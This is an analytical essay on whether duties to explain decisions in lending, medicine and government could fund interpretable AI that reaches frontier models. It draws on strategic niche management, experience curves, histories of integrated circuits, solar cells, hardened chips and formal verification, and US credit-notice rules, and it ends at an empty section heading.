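# Can demand from credit, medicine and government fund interpretable AI that reaches frontier models?

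## Protected niches, interpretable models and the question that joins them

Interpretable artificial intelligence (AI) uses models whose workings a person can follow. According to strategic niche management, an idea from research on sustainability transitions (shifts from polluting technologies to cleaner ones), a technology too weak for the open market can mature in a protected niche, where it faces less competition, and then spread. Lenders, hospitals and public bodies often have to explain their decisions, so their demand might create such a niche for interpretable AI. It is harder to say whether that demand could also pay for advances that reach frontier models, the most capable of today's general-purpose systems.

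Interpretable models rarely win buyers on capability alone. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), a paper on language models in finance, gives the usual account: deep neural networks are the most accurate, while linear models, decision trees and rule-based systems are easier to read but may miss complicated dependencies between inputs. Yet some buyers cannot just choose the most accurate model. In healthcare and finance, the motive for interpretability is often regulatory scrutiny and ethical accountability, according to the case studies in *Transparent AI* (2025). In lending, the standards for justifying credit and loan decisions "largely dictate" fully transparent systems, according to *Task 3*, a chapter of guidance on explaining AI decisions from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator.

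The amount of accuracy these buyers give up is disputed. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that there is no general trade-off. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises her case that developers can usually build an interpretable model about as accurate as an opaque one, given some additional work and a lot of subject-matter expertise. If Rudin is right, the handicap is mostly the high price of expert time, which is the kind of handicap a protected niche should reduce. Her argument is weaker for images and speech, where the ICO expects the most effective methods to be opaque.

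### One loan, three kinds of interpretability

"Interpretable" has three quite different meanings, and money spent on one kind of interpretability does not automatically help the others. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with a steady job, high debts and two missed payments.

The bank might use an interpretable-by-design model, built so that a person can follow how its inputs produce its output. A common type is the generalized additive model, whose score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input and sometimes for pairs of inputs. For example, every applicant might start at 620 points and need 600 to get the loan. The steady job adds 25, the debts subtract 30 and the missed payments subtract 40, which leaves 575. That sum is the reason for the refusal, and anyone can check that without the missed payments the applicant would have reached 615 and got the loan. Models like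 this work well on tabular data, which is arranged in rows and named columns. They are readable only while they are small. The ICO warns that even a decision tree or rule list becomes hard to follow when it has thousands of features.

The bank might instead use a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards to account for an opaque model's output. Two such methods are SHAP, which divides the difference between this applicant's score and an average score among the inputs, and LIME, which varies the inputs slightly and fits a simple model to the results. The letter to the applicant could read just like the one from the points-based model, with missed payments at the top, but it would rest on an estimate of how the forest behaves. The ICO says such tools are often "imperfect approximations" and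 that relying on them too heavily may mislead.

Now suppose that a language model reads the whole file, including bank statements and covering letter, and recommends refusal. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's internal computation to find out what its parts do. They might search for an internal pattern that tracks the applicant's ethnicity, suppress it, and see whether the recommendation changes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers at his company found over 30 million "features" (combinations of neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts) in one medium-sized commercial model, and he thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more. The researchers have also traced short chains of features, for example from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when someone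 asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Practical benefits have come more slowly, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) acknowledged that methods from this research did not at the time outperform baselines that treat the model as a black box.

Only mechanistic interpretability has the internals of frontier models as its main subject. A bank that buys a better points-based model meets its own need without funding research on language models, so demand for interpretable models could be real and still do nothing to make frontier models interpretable.

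### Where strategic niche management comes from

The theory grew out of evolutionary economics. Nelson and Winter, and separately Dosi, argued in 1982 that technologies change through variation, selection and retention. Laboratories produce new designs, and markets and users take up a few of them. Engineers then turn what has worked into shared habits about which problems to work on and how. Nelson and Winter called these habits a technological regime. Later writers, Frank Geels above all, widened the term to include users, regulators and infrastructure, so an incumbent regime now means the dominant technology together with the skills, rules, tools and markets around it. *Strategic Niche Management as a Tool for Transition*, a report from a European Union project on transport, uses the concept to explain why most technical change is incremental. A radical design needs changes in regulation,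 consumer preferences, infrastructure and prices, which take time and meet resistance, sometimes inside the organisation promoting the design.

In AI the incumbent regime consists of large general-purpose neural networks and everything that has grown up around them. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, applied the economics of lock-in to deep learning, the family of methods behind these networks. They point out that its key ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, but it took off only in the 2010s, helped by graphics processors developed for video games. Its success attracted investment in more data and computing infrastructure, which strengthened it further. In their sample of preprints, research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than other research and focused less on health. It also received about twice as many citations,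 an average of 26 against 14, and a gap remained after they controlled for topic. Their comparison of organisations stops in 2020, before ChatGPT, so it covers only the early part of the trend.

Biological mutation is blind, but engineers anticipate what the market will select and try to influence it, for instance by educating users or lobbying regulators. Arie Rip and Johan Schot built a "quasi-evolutionary" theory on this difference in the 1990s. If people can shape selection, they can also suspend part of it while a promising design improves. Schot, Hoogma and Elzen, in *Strategies for shifting technological systems* (1994), a paper about the car, defined strategic niche management as "the controlled development and breakdown of protected spaces" for new applications on their way to market. Kemp, Schot and Hoogma, in *Regime shifts to sustainability through processes of niche formation*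 (1998), added experimentation as the means, with the aims of learning whether the new technology is desirable and speeding up its development and use.

Duties to explain fit these definitions loosely. Legislators wrote them to protect applicants, patients and citizens, and an improvement in interpretable AI would be a side effect. They also lack a planned "breakdown", the point at which the technology has to survive without protection. But the theory allows for niches that nobody designed, such as remote areas without infrastructure, or buyers who will pay more for a product that performs worse. A lender with a duty to explain resembles such a buyer, but has less choice.

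Three processes inside a niche decide whether it produces anything:

- Expectations have to become shared, specific and tangible, so that different parties invest in the same thing. Hype does damage here. In 2023 the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, a claim which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls false and places in the context of lobbying against AI regulation.

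- Learning has to cover users, rules and markets as well as engineering, and has to be able to overturn the assumptions that the project started with. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) suggests how much a demanding customer could add. In mainstream machine learning a new method must show gains on established benchmarks, and the paper complains that interpretability research has no such "forcing function" and gets little feedback from deployment. A bank that must defend every refusal would at least supply some.

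- Networks have to bring in varied participants with something at stake. For interpretable AI that would mean compliance staff, clinicians, regulators and the people on the receiving end of decisions, besides the researchers.

Geels and Raven added in 2006 that a niche grows only when someone turns the lessons of local projects into knowledge shared between projects, such as design rules and common agendas. A bank that keeps its modelling methods to itself may learn a great deal without contributing to the niche. The theory's founders also became less confident. After a multi-year programme on sustainable transport, Hoogma, Kemp, Schot and Truffer wrote in *Experimenting for Sustainable Transport* (2002) that they had been "certainly over-optimistic" about the method as a tool for transition. The feedback by which a technology escapes its niche was far weaker than they had expected and seemed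 to need five years or more.

### Getting out of the niche

Adrian Smith and Rob Raven's *What is protective space?* (2012) reworked the idea of protection by dividing it into three functions. Shielding holds off competition from the mainstream market. Nurturing supports improvement, and includes the work on expectations, learning and networks. Empowering helps the technology succeed outside the protected space. Smith and Raven treat empowering as political work, in which advocates with unequal resources try to persuade people who have no obligation to support them.

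They describe two routes out of a protected niche. On the fit-and-conform route, the technology becomes competitive under the existing market's rules. Interpretable credit models would have done this if banks in countries with no duty to explain preferred them for their accuracy and cost. On the stretch-and-transform route, the main market's rules change in the technology's favour. This would happen if legislators required developers of general-purpose models to show how those models reach consequential decisions. The second route is politically harder because it imposes costs on incumbents.

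Smith had already noticed that a niche interacts most easily with a regime it resembles, and so changes it very little, while regimes are closed to niches that would require deep change. Often a regime adopts only a convenient component of a niche and otherwise continues as before. A bank that adds SHAP to a random forest has arguably done this, because it takes the vocabulary of explanation from interpretability research but keeps the opaque model. Something similar can happen without customers noticing. The ICO found that some organisations in banking and insurance use interpretable models for decisions about customers but run opaque "challenger" models alongside them, to benchmark the interpretable models and to choose or construct their inputs.

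### The experience curve

Protection makes economic sense if the technology gets cheaper or better with use, an effect that economists call learning-by-doing. The simplest way to write it down is the experience curve:

C(Q) = C₀ (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative production, the total made so far, and C(Q) is the cost of a unit at that point. C₀ is the unit cost when Q = Q₀, and b measures how steeply cost falls. Doubling Q multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b), whatever the starting point. The learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). With b = 0.322, it is about 20%.

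T. P. Wright first reported the pattern in aircraft production in 1936, and *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls it Wright's law. *Unit Formulation*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the same curve with the minus sign included in b. In its 80% example, the second unit costs 80% as much as the first, and the fourth costs 80% as much as the second. Solar panel prices have fallen about 20% with each doubling of global capacity for more than four decades, according to Our World in Data. The rate depends on what one measures. Henderson, in *The Experience Curve*, says labour hours traditionally fall 10 to 15% per doubling, and that his firm, the Boston Consulting Group, chose the name "experience curve" in 1966 to describe how overall cost behaves.

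A "unit" of interpretable AI is best defined as a model that someone has built, validated and got past a reviewer, because copying finished software costs next to nothing. Suppose the tenth such model costs $1 million. At a 20% learning rate, meaning that cost falls 20% each time the total number built doubles, the twentieth costs $800,000, the fortieth $640,000 and the eightieth $512,000. Three more doublings would require a total of 640 models, and a small sector may run out of customers before then. Meanwhile, opaque models are also getting cheaper as more are built, and they have far more users.

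The curve also doesn't establish that production causes costs to fall. The reasoning behind it, as *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) sets it out, is that cumulative production stands for experience, which leads to improvements that lower cost. But cost might instead fall over time through research that would have happened anyway. It is seldom possible to tell the two apart from the data, because cumulative production usually grows along a smooth exponential path, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that Wright's law and a plain time trend then give similar predictions. If cost falls with time regardless of production, the extra demand that protection creates from banks and hospitals would do very little to lower it.

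### The chain

Applying strategic niche management to interpretable AI is an analogy, and it does not seem to have a literature of its own, though some work comes close. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, takes the idea of a regime from transition studies but uses it to ask how to govern AI as a whole. *Strategic Niche Management (SNM) beyond sustainability* applies the niche concept to mobile payments, with privacy as the social value at stake, and finds that most of it still works. It also finds that people pursue sustainability as a promising value but defend privacy as a bottom line. That difference probably applies here, because explanation looks more like privacy. A bank that regards explanation as a bottom line will spend only enough to satisfy the regulator.

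For the analogy to hold, four things have to be true, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. The law protects. Duties to explain must keep opaque models out of some uses, or at least make them more expensive there. If an opaque model with a SHAP report satisfies the regulator, the shield is thin.

2. Protection creates demand. Buyers must spend money on interpretable AI that they would not otherwise have spent. They could also keep their old scorecards, or go back to deciding by hand.

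3. Demand pays for learning. The spending has to be large enough to move the technology down its curve, and the lessons have to circulate beyond the firm that paid for them.

4. Learning transfers. Transfer means the use, outside the niche, of knowledge, tools or people developed inside it. Expertise in points-based models for tabular data would have to help someone who is trying to understand a language model.

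Amodei has made the commercial argument closest to this chain, though without the theory. He writes that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" to adoption in some uses, such as mortgage assessments. He says Anthropic will therefore try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries that especially value explanations. He does not want governments to mandate inspections of models' internals yet because, he argues, nobody knows what such a law should require. His strategy is therefore fit-and-conform. This is a statement of intent by someone with a product to sell, not evidence that the revenue exists. But the strategy would avoid what looks like the weakest link in the chain, the transfer of lessons to language models, because a frontier developer that sells its own interpretability work to banks is already studying those models.

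## How earlier protected niches fed the mainstream or stayed apart

Learning from protected niches has spread to mainstream markets before. American missile and space programmes bought almost all of the first integrated circuits, and satellites used almost all of the early solar cells, but both technologies later reached ordinary homes. Radiation-hardened chips and formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification) also had customers who cared more about performance than price, but much less of what they paid for has reached other users. Protection was strong in all four cases, so something else must explain the difference.

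### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts transistors and the connections between them on a single piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built one by hand in 1958, and in 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to manufacture them. The first circuits were slow, each replaced only a handful of components, and they cost many times as much as separate transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Aerospace and military engineers were among the few willing to pay that price for small size and low power. In 1961 Texas Instruments built the US Air Force a demonstration computer in which 587 integrated circuits did the work of 8,500 conventional components.

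The Apollo spacecraft and the Minuteman II nuclear missile dominated early demand for integrated circuits. Apollo's guidance computer needed 200,000 Fairchild circuits, according to the Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success*. The museum says Minuteman II had overtaken Apollo as a customer by 1965.

Other customers soon started buying too, as the table shows. The figures for shipments and government purchases come from *The Integrated Circuit*, a chapter of the online History of Computer Communications, which credits the economist Richard Nelson. The average prices come from another economist, John Tilton, who published them in 1971.

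| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | Government purchases ($ million) | Government share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | $2.33 |

Other estimates differ in detail. FedTech's *How government helped spur microchip industry* (2018) puts the price of a chip at $32 in 1961 and $1.25 in 1971. Electronics World's *Integrated circuit industry* (1965) puts the military share of 1964 sales at only about 65%. The FedTech article also repeats a claim that NASA was buying 60% of all circuits by the mid-1960s, which looks too high. Fairchild shipped about 100,000 circuits for Apollo in 1964, while total shipments that year were about 2.2 million circuits (their dollar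 value divided by Tilton's average price).

The same calculation gives about 80,000 circuits in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. On these figures, the average price fell about 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. Circuits were also becoming more complex, so the price per transistor fell faster.

Government spending rose every year, but private spending rose faster, from nothing in 1962 to $197 million in 1968. This commercial market grew without anyone having to withdraw the protection. Manufacturers used the same basic process for missile circuits and computer circuits, so what they learned from military orders helped them fill commercial ones. Computer makers also wanted small, reliable parts. Scientific Data Systems shipped the first commercial computer with integrated circuits in 1964, although IBM waited until 1969.

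Knowledge also moved easily. Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented, had a policy of sharing the technology, and staff who left took it to other companies. Gordon Teal went to Texas Instruments. William Shockley started his own company, and eight of his recruits left to found Fairchild. David Mowery, an economist who studies technology policy, adds that federal research money built up university laboratories and paid to train a large group of scientists and engineers.

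Kilby and Noyce invented the integrated circuit without needing a military contract, so the government mattered mainly as a customer. Computer makers would probably have bought the circuits eventually, and it is hard to know how many years the missile orders saved.

### Radiation-hardened chips

The Pentagon soon lost its influence over the industry it had helped to start. Military and aerospace customers accounted for half of US semiconductor sales in 1960 and about 10% in 1979. By then chipmakers were designing for the much larger commercial markets, and the chips in weapons were falling behind. In 1980 the Pentagon picked contractors for a catch-up programme called Very High Speed Integrated Circuits. The programme required contractors to share solutions to production problems and ran workshops for outside firms. By 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving the programme's first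 generation of chips.

Radiation-hardened chips are an extreme case of the same problem. In space, a charged particle can flip a stored bit or trigger a short circuit that destroys the chip. Radiation also builds up charge in the insulating layers until the transistors no longer switch properly. Engineers respond with special wafers, larger transistors and triplicate circuits, in which two working copies override a faulty one. These measures take up area and power and usually slow the chip down. Testing then takes years, while commercial chips keep improving.

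The RAD750, made by the defence company BAE Systems, is a hardened version of the PowerPC 750, a 1997 processor that Apple put in the first iMac. It runs at up to 200 megahertz in the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, while the 1998 iMac ran at 233. About 150 RAD750s were in spacecraft by 2010, whereas Apple sold around 800,000 iMacs in 1998 alone. Because the cost of design and testing is spread over so few sales, each new generation of hardened chips is very expensive and arrives late.

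More money would not have solved this, because hardly anyone on the ground wants radiation-hardened chips. A phone maker gains nothing from a chip that can survive for years in orbit. Stray particles do flip bits in data centres, but error-correcting memory deals with most of those errors more cheaply. Some spacecraft now use mainstream chips instead. The Ingenuity helicopter, which travelled to Mars with the Perseverance rover, used a Qualcomm phone processor that was far faster than the rover's hardened one. Its designers accepted more risk in return for the speed. Where other spacecraft designers can accept that risk too, mainstream chips replace hardened ones and the protected market shrinks.

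### Solar cells

Solar cells started in a market almost as narrow. Satellites used 96% of the cells sold in 1974, according to the energy researcher Gregory Nemet in *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model* (2005). Electricity in orbit was so hard to get that solar could compete even at more than $200 per kilowatt-hour. By 1979, buyers on Earth made up 64% of the market.

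*Solar Photovoltaics* (Nemet, 2012) describes the series of niches that followed. Telephone companies put panels on remote repeater stations, families used them in off-grid homes, and manufacturers put small cells in calculators, watches and toys. These customers kept the industry growing from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, when energy prices were falling and governments had lost interest. Japan then subsidised rooftop panels, cutting the subsidy to zero over ten years. Germany's guaranteed prices for solar power created a much larger market in the 2000s. Each group of customers would pay a little less than the one before, and started buying when panels became cheap enough.

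Solar panels became cheaper almost immediately after they left their first niche, satellites. Satellite panels had to work for 20 years without maintenance, but those sold for use on Earth in the mid-1970s lasted between six months and two years. Manufacturers built some of the earliest panels for Earth from rejected space cells. They could also use the whole silicon wafer, including the poorer edges, and a cheaper finish on the glass. Nemet finds that the average price fell by two-thirds between 1975 and 1979, and that technical improvements explain less than half of the fall. He estimates that the switch to cheaper panels for use on Earth explains most of the rest. It is unclear how much of the price gap reflected lower quality and how much reflected satellite owners' willingness to overpay.

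The long-run learning rate was between 17% and 26%, depending on which of two price surveys one uses. If the market grew 15% a year, modules would reach $0.30 a watt in 2039 at the higher rate and in 2067 at the lower one. They actually reached that price around 2020, largely because the market grew much faster.

A learning rate describes the fall in cost but doesn't explain it, so Nemet also modelled costs from 1980 to 2001 using factors such as factory size, panel efficiency and the price of silicon. Larger factories accounted for 43% of the fall, better efficiency for 30% and cheaper silicon, thanks to the chip industry, for 12%. Factors in which production experience probably played a role, such as fewer defective panels and less wasted silicon, accounted for only about 10%. The efficiency gains also came more from laboratories than from factories, since universities and government programmes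 set 10 of the 16 efficiency records after 1980.

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, extended the analysis to 2012, when module costs had fallen from $29.07 a watt to $1.08 in 2015 dollars. They attribute 59% of the fall to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to learning-by-doing. They agree with Nemet that experience mattered little, but they attribute only 8% of the fall between 1980 and 2001 to factory size, compared with 46% in *Beyond the learning curve* (Nemet, 2006), the published version of his study.

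The difference comes mostly from assumptions. In Nemet's model, all costs scale with factory size raised to the power −0.18. The typical factory grows 112-fold, which would multiply cost by about 0.43. Kavlak and colleagues use a steeper exponent, −0.27, but apply it only to costs other than materials. They also start from a larger factory and measure its size in panels instead of watts, to avoid counting efficiency gains twice. Their factory therefore grows less than fivefold, which multiplies the affected costs by about 0.66. Their method looks more careful, although they had to reconstruct the early costs from scattered sources.

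Demand could still have been essential, because companies build large factories and pay for research when they expect to sell more. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that market-expanding policies account for about 60% of the fall in solar's cost, assuming that companies did half of the research and that those policies prompted it. If company research contributed nothing, the share would drop to about a third. The comparison is less encouraging for software. Copying a program is already nearly free and there is no larger factory to build, so most cost reductions would have to come from research and practice.

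### Formal verification

A developer who wants to prove a program correct first writes down, in logic, what it must do. For a train controller, one requirement might be that two trains never occupy the same section of track. A tool then breaks the claim that the program meets this requirement into many small theorems, proves most of them automatically and leaves the rest to an engineer. The finished proof covers every possible input, not just the ones somebody tested. But it shows only that the program meets the written requirements, so a mistake in them will carry over into the finished software.

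Railways adopted formal methods because a driverless train has nobody on board to correct a software error. Matra Transport used one, the B method, for line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. Its engineers wrote about 115,000 lines of formal models, proved nearly 28,000 small theorems and generated 86,000 lines of code. They reported finding no errors in that code after completing the proofs. Siemens, which took over Matra's rail business, later used B on other lines, including one in New York. The European standard for railway software strongly recommends formal methods for the most safety-critical systems.

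Aviation came to rely on proof more gradually. In 2003 Astrée, a tool from the École normale supérieure in Paris, proved that 132,000 lines of flight-control code for the Airbus A340 contained no run-time errors, such as division by zero. In 2011 the industry's software standard, DO-178C, gained a supplement that lets manufacturers substitute proof for some tests. In both industries the regulator already demanded so much testing that proof could save money, an advantage it lacked in ordinary software.

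Some of this work reached other industries through tools and the people who built them. After a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, developed an automatic analyser to look for similar errors. They founded a company, PolySpace, which also sold its tools to carmakers, and MathWorks bought it in 2007. SPARK, a programming language designed for proving programs correct and long used in military aircraft, reached the chipmaker Nvidia around 2018. Nvidia wanted it for security-critical firmware, the low-level software built into its chips.

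Most of the largest commercial users of these methods drew on decades of open academic research and did not rely on railway suppliers. Intel expanded its use of proof after a flaw in the Pentium's division circuit cost it $475 million in 1994. Microsoft's researchers built a tool to check drivers, the programs that connect Windows to printers and other devices, because faulty drivers kept crashing customers' computers. Amazon's engineers reported in 2015 that they had used TLA+, a specification language from Leslie Lamport, on ten large systems. In one database they found an error that took at least 35 steps to appear and that ordinary testing would be very unlikely to catch. Mozilla added verified cryptographic code from academic researchers to Firefox in 2017.

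The methods that spread furthest usually stop short of a full proof. PolySpace looks for particular kinds of error, and Amazon checked designs but did not prove the code. Complete proof is still expensive. The team behind seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about 20 person-years proving 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Most commercial software changes too often, and its failures cost too little, to justify that much work. Rail and aviation probably helped by providing successful examples and paying some specialists' wages, but they did not make proof cheap enough for everyone else.

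### How long transfer takes

Hoogma and his co-authors found in 2002 that transport technologies spread only weakly beyond their niches, and took five years or more to do so. Researchers then began studying for longer periods how technologies developed, such as biogas in Denmark and the Netherlands, and looked more closely at how niches and regimes affect each other.

Five years looks like the fast end of the range for a technology to move from a protected niche to the mainstream. Private customers were buying most integrated circuits by 1967, five years after the first substantial sales. Solar cells first powered a satellite in 1958, and in 2012 Nemet still described solar power as too expensive to spread widely without further large improvements. Formal verification took two decades to spread from the Paris Métro to Nvidia. Transport may be an unusually slow case, because a new kind of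 vehicle often needs new infrastructure and rules. Software can spread faster, but so can its competitors, and if a technology takes ten years to mature, its intended market may have changed by then.

### Conditions for transfer

The four cases suggest six conditions that one can check for other niches, including those in credit, medicine and government:

1. A shared production base. Improvements for the protected customer should also improve what everyone else buys. Missile and computer circuits came from the same process, but hardened chips often need their own designs and materials. For software, the equivalent is common code, tools and staff.

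2. Growing volume. Sales should keep rising, and the protected customers' share should fall because others are joining. Government purchases of integrated circuits did exactly this. Hardened processors sold in the hundreds.

3. A chain of successive niches. There should be a next group of customers who will accept the product at its current price and quality. Solar had several. Hardened chips had almost nowhere to go after satellites and weapons.

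4. Mobile people. Specialists should be able to take what they know to employers outside the niche, as Shockley's recruits did when they founded Fairchild.

5. Open knowledge. Outsiders should be able to learn the methods without joining the original project. Bell Labs' policy on transistors is the clearest example, and academic publication did the same for formal verification.

6. A requirement that the main market comes to value. Computer makers wanted small, reliable circuits, and households wanted electricity. Few people outside space and defence need resistance to heavy radiation.

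Volume and a shared requirement probably matter more than open knowledge and mobile people, since they better separate the successes from the failures. Formal verification had open knowledge and mobile people, but full proof stayed rare because most software companies did not value certainty enough to pay for it. The Pentagon's chip programme also had plenty of information-sharing but achieved little. A shared requirement may itself produce the volume. Four cases cannot settle which conditions matter most, because several explanations fit each one.

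Historians also write more about successful technologies, which makes niches look more productive than they are. The two successes here aren't independent, since solar manufacturers bought silicon from the chip industry's suppliers and borrowed its methods. Nemet points out that solar was lucky to have its early customers, because many technologies have no natural niche outside government support.

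In the late 1950s the US Army paid RCA to develop a rival to the integrated circuit, the Micro-Module, which stacked small ceramic wafers carrying conventional components. The project had a rich customer, a serious military need and a capable manufacturer, but integrated circuits made it obsolete within a few years. A niche that meets all six conditions could therefore still be protecting a technology that a rival will replace, though a niche that fails on both volume and a shared requirement is unlikely to feed the mainstream.

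## Credit: what lenders must explain and which models the rules favour

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. If a duty to explain can create a protected market for interpretable AI, it should have done so in credit. But the duty applies to what a lender tells the applicant, and a lender can use any kind of model as long as the stated reasons are accurate. Since 2025, federal regulators have also dropped or softened several rules that made opaque models riskier to use.

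### From the refusal to the letter

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and federal rules called Regulation B implement it. The applicant in the earlier example scored 575 points when the bank required 600.

Regulation B restricts which facts about a person the bank may use to produce that score, but not the kind of model that combines them, so a neural network is as lawful as a scorecard. It does define a category of statistically sound scoring systems, mainly to settle when a lender may consider age.

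A bank that refuses a completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving it. The notice must either give the specific reasons for the refusal or say that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days. In both cases, the bank must be able to produce the reasons.

Those reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A bank can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The form of the model could matter here, because someone has to work out which factors lowered the score.

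The commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. The bank can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for either people who only just passed or all applicants. It then gives as its reasons the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average.

Suppose applicants who only just passed averaged +10 points for their jobs, −8 for debts and −22 for missed payments. Our applicant got +25, −30 and −40, which is 22 points short on debts and 18 on missed payments, so debts are the main reason for the refusal. If the lender instead uses the averages for all applicants, say +15, −20 and −5, the shortfall is 10 points on debts and 35 on missed payments, so missed payments become the main reason. Two lawful methods therefore give different main reasons, even though the model is completely readable. With only three factors, either letter would probably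 mention both debts and missed payments, but with thirty, the choice of method could decide which factors the applicant hears about.

For a points-based model, comparing the applicant with everyone else is the same calculation as the post-hoc method SHAP:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over all applicants

Here fⱼ(xⱼ) is the number of points this applicant gets for factor j, and φⱼ is the factor's contribution relative to the average. The contributions are −35 for missed payments, −10 for debts and +10 for the job.

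An opaque model has no separate points for each factor, so SHAP constructs them. It adds the applicant's details one at a time, fills in the missing ones with values from other applicants, and averages the change in the prediction from each detail over different orders. Suppose a random forest predicts a 10% risk of default with no information about the applicant, 15% with only the debts, 12% with only the missed payments, and 40% with both. Debts add 5 points if they come first and 28 if they come second, so SHAP assigns them the average, 16.5. Missed payments get 13.5. Together they account for the whole rise of 30 points, but 23 of those points come from the combination, which a letter listing two separate reasons would not mention.

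Lenders with opaque models must rely on another sentence in the commentary, which allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two methods the commentary describes. It is unclear what that means for a model that has no points to compare. Lenders with scorecards avoid this question, so interpretable models have a small advantage in legal certainty.

Wording the letter requires even less insight into the model. The bank must name a factor that counted against the applicant even if its connection with repayment is obscure. It need not explain how or why the factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. When the refusal relies on a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, also requires the bank to disclose the credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it. Credit bureaus supply those factors with the score, so the bank can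 buy that part of the explanation.

If the reasons are wrong, a court can award the applicant any actual losses plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, the punitive damages cannot exceed $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower. Those sums matter to a small lender, but a large one would be unlikely to rebuild its models to avoid them. Regulators can also impose penalties, so a lender's incentive to give accurate reasons depends heavily on whether regulators check them.

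### The withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, used to be strict about complex models. In circular 2022-03, it said that the duty to give specific reasons applies however complicated the algorithm is. The law firm Krieg DeVault quotes the circular's central point, that a lender cannot excuse a failure to comply by saying its technology is too opaque to understand. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

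Under Circular 2023-03, lenders could not tick the closest item on Regulation B's checklist of sample reasons if it did not reflect the real reason. For instance, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, and the bureau did not dispute the content of any of them in its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Its main explanation was that it no longer wanted to issue guidance of this kind. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau also said that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that it would not rely on the documents in the meantime.

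The legal duty did not change, because the circulars only interpreted a regulation that remains in force. Consumers' lawyers can still use the bureau's old reasoning in court, and the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, has published advice on how to do it (NCLC, 2025). For interpretable AI, the biggest loss is probably the footnote on post-hoc methods, which was the closest federal credit guidance came to stating that some models are too opaque to explain properly.

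### The April 2026 rule and the lawsuit

On April 22, 2026 the CFPB published a final rule that changed other parts of Regulation B. According to the National Law Review, it made three core changes:

- It removed disparate-impact liability, under which a lender could break the law with a neutral-looking policy that hurt a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm.

- It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now covers only words and images, and no longer reaches decisions such as where to open branches.

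- It stopped for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which aim to help people who would otherwise be refused.

None of these concerns the notice that a refused applicant receives, so the duty to give specific and accurate reasons survives.

Disparate-impact liability gave lenders a different motive to understand their models. A lender that found a gap in approval rates between racial groups had to ask which inputs caused it, and whether another model would predict defaults equally well with a smaller gap. Those questions are easier to answer with a generalized additive model, because a developer can see and change the function for each input. But software can also search for fairer versions of an opaque model by training many and comparing them. The rule therefore removes some demand for interpretable models,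 but it probably removes more demand for fairness testing in general.

Discrimination through a proxy remains illegal if the lender intentionally designed or applied the proxy. An interpretable model makes proxies easier to find. Some lenders may not want this, because keeping a proxy they know about could look like intent.

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in the federal district court for Massachusetts to overturn all three changes. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). If the plaintiffs win, lenders will again have a federal reason under ECOA to look for unintended disparities. The duty to give reasons will stay the same either way, because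 nobody in the case is challenging it.

Other laws also limit the rule's effect. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. States can bring cases too. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over allegations that included disparate impact in its automated underwriting. A national lender cannot easily run a separate model for Massachusetts, so the strictest states may influence its choice of model.

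### Bank supervision after SR 11-7

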